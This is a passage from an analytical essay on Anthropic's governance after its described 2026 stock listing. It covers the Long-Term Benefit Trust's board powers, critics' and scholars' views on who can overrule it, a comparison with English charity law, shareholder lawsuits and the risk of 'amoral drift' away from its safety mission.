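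The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which carries votes for directors but no right to profits. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by the company's legal advisers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. By October 2026 it elected four of seven. One of those seats had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, loops also asked Anthropic to release the trust agreement, which was still unpublished, arguing that the public has an interest in who controls powerful AI.

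The trust exists for a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. English law would generally refuse to recognise such a trust unless its purpose was charitable, partly because somebody must be able to enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, examines who can enforce this one. Anthropic's lawyers had explained that the company could sue the trustees, and so could groups of shareholders with large enough stakes. But shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing an unsafe product that makes money. If the trust were a charity, the attorney general could bring that case.

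### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an IPO that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares sold for $83 in the IPO and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

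The listing also changed who picks the directors. The trust now elects three of the seven by itself, and other shareholders elect three. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes for those three seats, however much of the company they own. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the founders will probably control the committee.

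According to the share filing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, but that is true only if the seventh director counts as the trust's choice. The trust can no longer install a majority that the founders oppose, and the founders can't install one without the trust. If the two sides could not agree on a seventh director, a board of six might split evenly. Before the listing, the chief executive, one of the founders, broke ties.

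The founders may have another way to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that they can do so together with the employees. Employees other than the co-founders receive a class of stock that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

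According to Anthropic's filing, the trustees can judge independently whether the company is striking the right balance because the arrangements minimise their exposure to its financial performance. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the people who oversee the company for the foundation also sit on the company's board. But Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors they choose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to remove them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

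### Should anyone be able to overrule the trust?

Critics worried about this before the listing. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. It also argued that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) see the same power as a strength. They studied companies that let self-appointed people sacrifice investors' profits for a mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission and whom it could not easily remove. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Seven American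 states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever, whose market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months. A year later Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board made a similar mistake in 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman. He returned, and the directors who had worried most about safety left. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust and remove its directors. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said this "kill switch" would make the trustees cautious because they would not want to lose their positions. He said they could push the company in a certain direction but would back off if investors strongly objected.

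Two failures are not much evidence about how such boards behave, and Unilever's shares may have fallen partly for other reasons. Fried and Reiter make a good case that a cautious trust will last longer. But AI Lab Watch asked whether the trust could make the company do something expensive, and a trust that always backs down would not. It also matters who can overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, that power now belongs mainly to the people who run the company and work there. They may care more about safety than outside investors do, but the trust was supposed to check them too.

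### The charity law questions

Like the example developer, Anthropic could not register as a charity in England. The table lists the facts about Anthropic that are relevant to the tests in charity law.

| Question | Answered by | What the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence of benefit? | Law, in part | A statement to shareholders every two years, using the board's own standards |
| Does harm outweigh the benefit? | Law, weakly; mostly voluntary promise | Directors must consider people the company affects; Anthropic created the trust and has agreed to outside evaluators |
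| Who benefits? | Not at all | No rule on prices, access or countries |
| Is private gain incidental? | Voluntary promise | Anthropic and its founders have pledged part of their wealth |
| Is its political activity for the public good? | Not at all | The directors decide what to lobby for |
| Who can challenge it? | Law | Shareholders with shares worth $2 million |

The main problem with evidence of public benefit is that the directors decide what to measure. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that people inside Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Gadinis was more hopeful, because a listed company must keep answering investors' questions. Securities law also punishes false statements to investors. But investors will mostly ask about risks to the company, and an AI system could do great harm to people who own no shares without reducing profits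 much.

Anthropic's most substantial promise on harm probably concerns outside evaluators. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will let them work inside it even if its competitors do not. They would be a little like the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, and could look at the work itself, which the Charity Commission did not do at the Alan Turing Institute. But a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, while Delaware's rules do not require a public benefit corporation to admit outside evaluators or to keep them.

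Neither the statute nor the company's stated benefit settles who benefits. Directors could spend everything on models for wealthy customers and reasonably claim that safer AI was good for humanity in the long term. They must consider people whom the company materially affects, possibly including workers who lose their jobs to AI, but those people cannot enforce this duty.

Private gain is the biggest difference between the company and a charity. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit, and its founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. At a value of $2 trillion, 5% would be worth $100 billion, about ten times the annual cost of all British charity tax reliefs. As with the example developer, giving away some of the profit does not make the rest a by-product.

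Delaware's rules do not mention politics. Mowshowitz understands the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work on its own and thinks any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. Only governments could impose such a slowdown, so the company has a reason to seek new laws. The reason may be a good one, because a company that stopped alone might lose to less careful rivals. But new rules could also burden its smaller competitors. Anyone judging the company's claim would have to look at the details of each proposal, as with the example developer's licensing law.

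### A $2 million ticket

Listing the shares made it far easier to sue over how Anthropic balances profit and public benefit. At a value of $2 trillion, meeting the 2% ownership threshold would cost about $40 billion. The $2 million alternative for listed companies came to roughly 18,000 shares at the opening price, which a foundation or a well-funded campaign group could afford. The groups that objected to OpenAI's restructuring could only ask an attorney general to act.

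However, shareholders who thought the directors had abandoned Anthropic's mission would still have to show that no sensible director would have made the decision, and shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors made it. An investor who thought Anthropic was spending too much on safety could also buy shares in order to sue. Neither would find it easy to win, and that difficulty protects the mission from shareholders who want more profit about as well as it protects directors accused of abandoning it.

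### Do companies drift away from their aims?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows his decision will not determine the result, so he sells even if he would rather the company stayed clean. Directors who fear such a bid may start polluting before one is made.

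*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders but left themselves exposed to their employees and the technology companies that supply their computing power, to whom they gave large stakes. These "superstakeholders" want profits as much as any investor, and can cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in order to get Altman back, and Microsoft offered them jobs. A few months later, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

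Anthropic has the same weak point. Google and Amazon have invested heavily in it, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. The founders' special share makes a hostile takeover very difficult, so Hart and Zingales's bidder is no longer much of a threat. But the share doesn't stop researchers from leaving, and because the company is listed, employees can see every day how much money a cautious decision has cost them.

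The chapter considers some remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals, or issue bonds that became more expensive for it if it abandoned its mission. But safety is hard to measure, and shares that employees receive in three years give them little reason to worry about a disaster in twenty. Few investors would buy the bonds. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

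The best reply is that company law is useful even though it cannot compel a company to be good. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors received such a high offer from Elon Musk in 2022 that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he would run the site badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. Defenders can add that courts seldom overrule charity trustees, so charity law also depends mostly on who the trustees are, and a company with carefully chosen directors may not be much worse off.

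The first part of the reply is right, but it applies to few decisions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that directors of an ordinary company already have wide freedom in everyday decisions, so the public benefit form matters mainly in unusual ones, such as a sale. The second part doesn't consider what happens when the directors change. A charity's trustees cannot start enriching investors, and the attorney general could stop them if they tried. New directors at Anthropic, however, could give profit much more weight than their predecessors did without breaking any rule, as long as they could still describe the result as a balance.

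Kreps thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Competition could bring that test soon. She expects open Chinese models to answer questions that Anthropic's models refuse, and wonders whether American companies will then loosen their safeguards. If Anthropic's directors loosened theirs after reading the evidence, a shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue them but would probably lose.
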